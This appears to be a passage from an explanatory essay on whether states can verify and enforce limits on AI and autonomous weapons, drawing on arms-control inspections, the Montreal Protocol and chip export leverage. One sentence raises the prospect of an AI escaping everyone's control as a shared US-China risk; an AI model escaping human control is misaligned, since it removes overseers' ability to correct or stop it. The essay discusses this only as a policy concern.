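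Limits on autonomous weapons are even harder to verify. A drone that a soldier steers and one that picks its own target can be the same machine with different software. Soldiers could usually tell when an enemy had used gas, but the wreckage left by the two kinds of drone attack may look identical. The logs that the Holy See wants would help investigators after a suspicious attack only if the army responsible handed them over.

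### Can states bind themselves?

States have accepted intrusive checks before, despite having no government above them. In the treaty on medium-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections that both would have called unthinkable a few years earlier. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched what left its gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

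A treaty can also change the payoffs, as a domestic law does. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with countries that stayed out. Those countries lost customers and suppliers, and eventually every member of the United Nations joined. Control over the supply of advanced chips could give an AI agreement similar force. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. Their governments and the United States could let them supply only countries that accept inspections. Unlike two armies fighting over territory, the United States and China also have a common interest, because neither would benefit if an AI escaped everyone's control.

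The sceptics can answer each of these points. Inspectors went to Votkinsk after Mikhail Gorbachev had decided to end the rivalry, and they counted missiles, which, unlike AI models, can't be copied or sent over a network. The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because chemical companies had substitutes to sell, but there is no substitute for a lead in AI. American controls on chip exports have already pushed China to build its own chip industry, so threatening to cut off supply works less well each year. Governments also change their minds, as the United States did when it reversed its votes at the United Nations within two years, and a rival will consider that when deciding whether to dismantle something.

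Whether states can agree to restrain AI depends largely on what their leaders think the winner would gain. If they believe the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, no fine or trade restriction would outweigh the gain from cheating, and each side would have to assume that the other was tempted to cheat. If they expect the lead to keep changing hands and to bring ordinary commercial advantages, much smaller penalties could deter cheating. Politicians who describe AI as a race that one country will win for good therefore make an agreement harder to reach, whether or not they are right.

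The United States and China could make smaller agreements now. They could tell each other about serious accidents, declare their largest data centres, and extend their promise to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons to the systems that warn of an attack. These steps are achievable because none would slow either country much. A limit on the pace of development would need inspections that don't exist yet. Governments that want the option in 2028 would have to start paying for the inspection technology now, while they still disagree about whether to use it.
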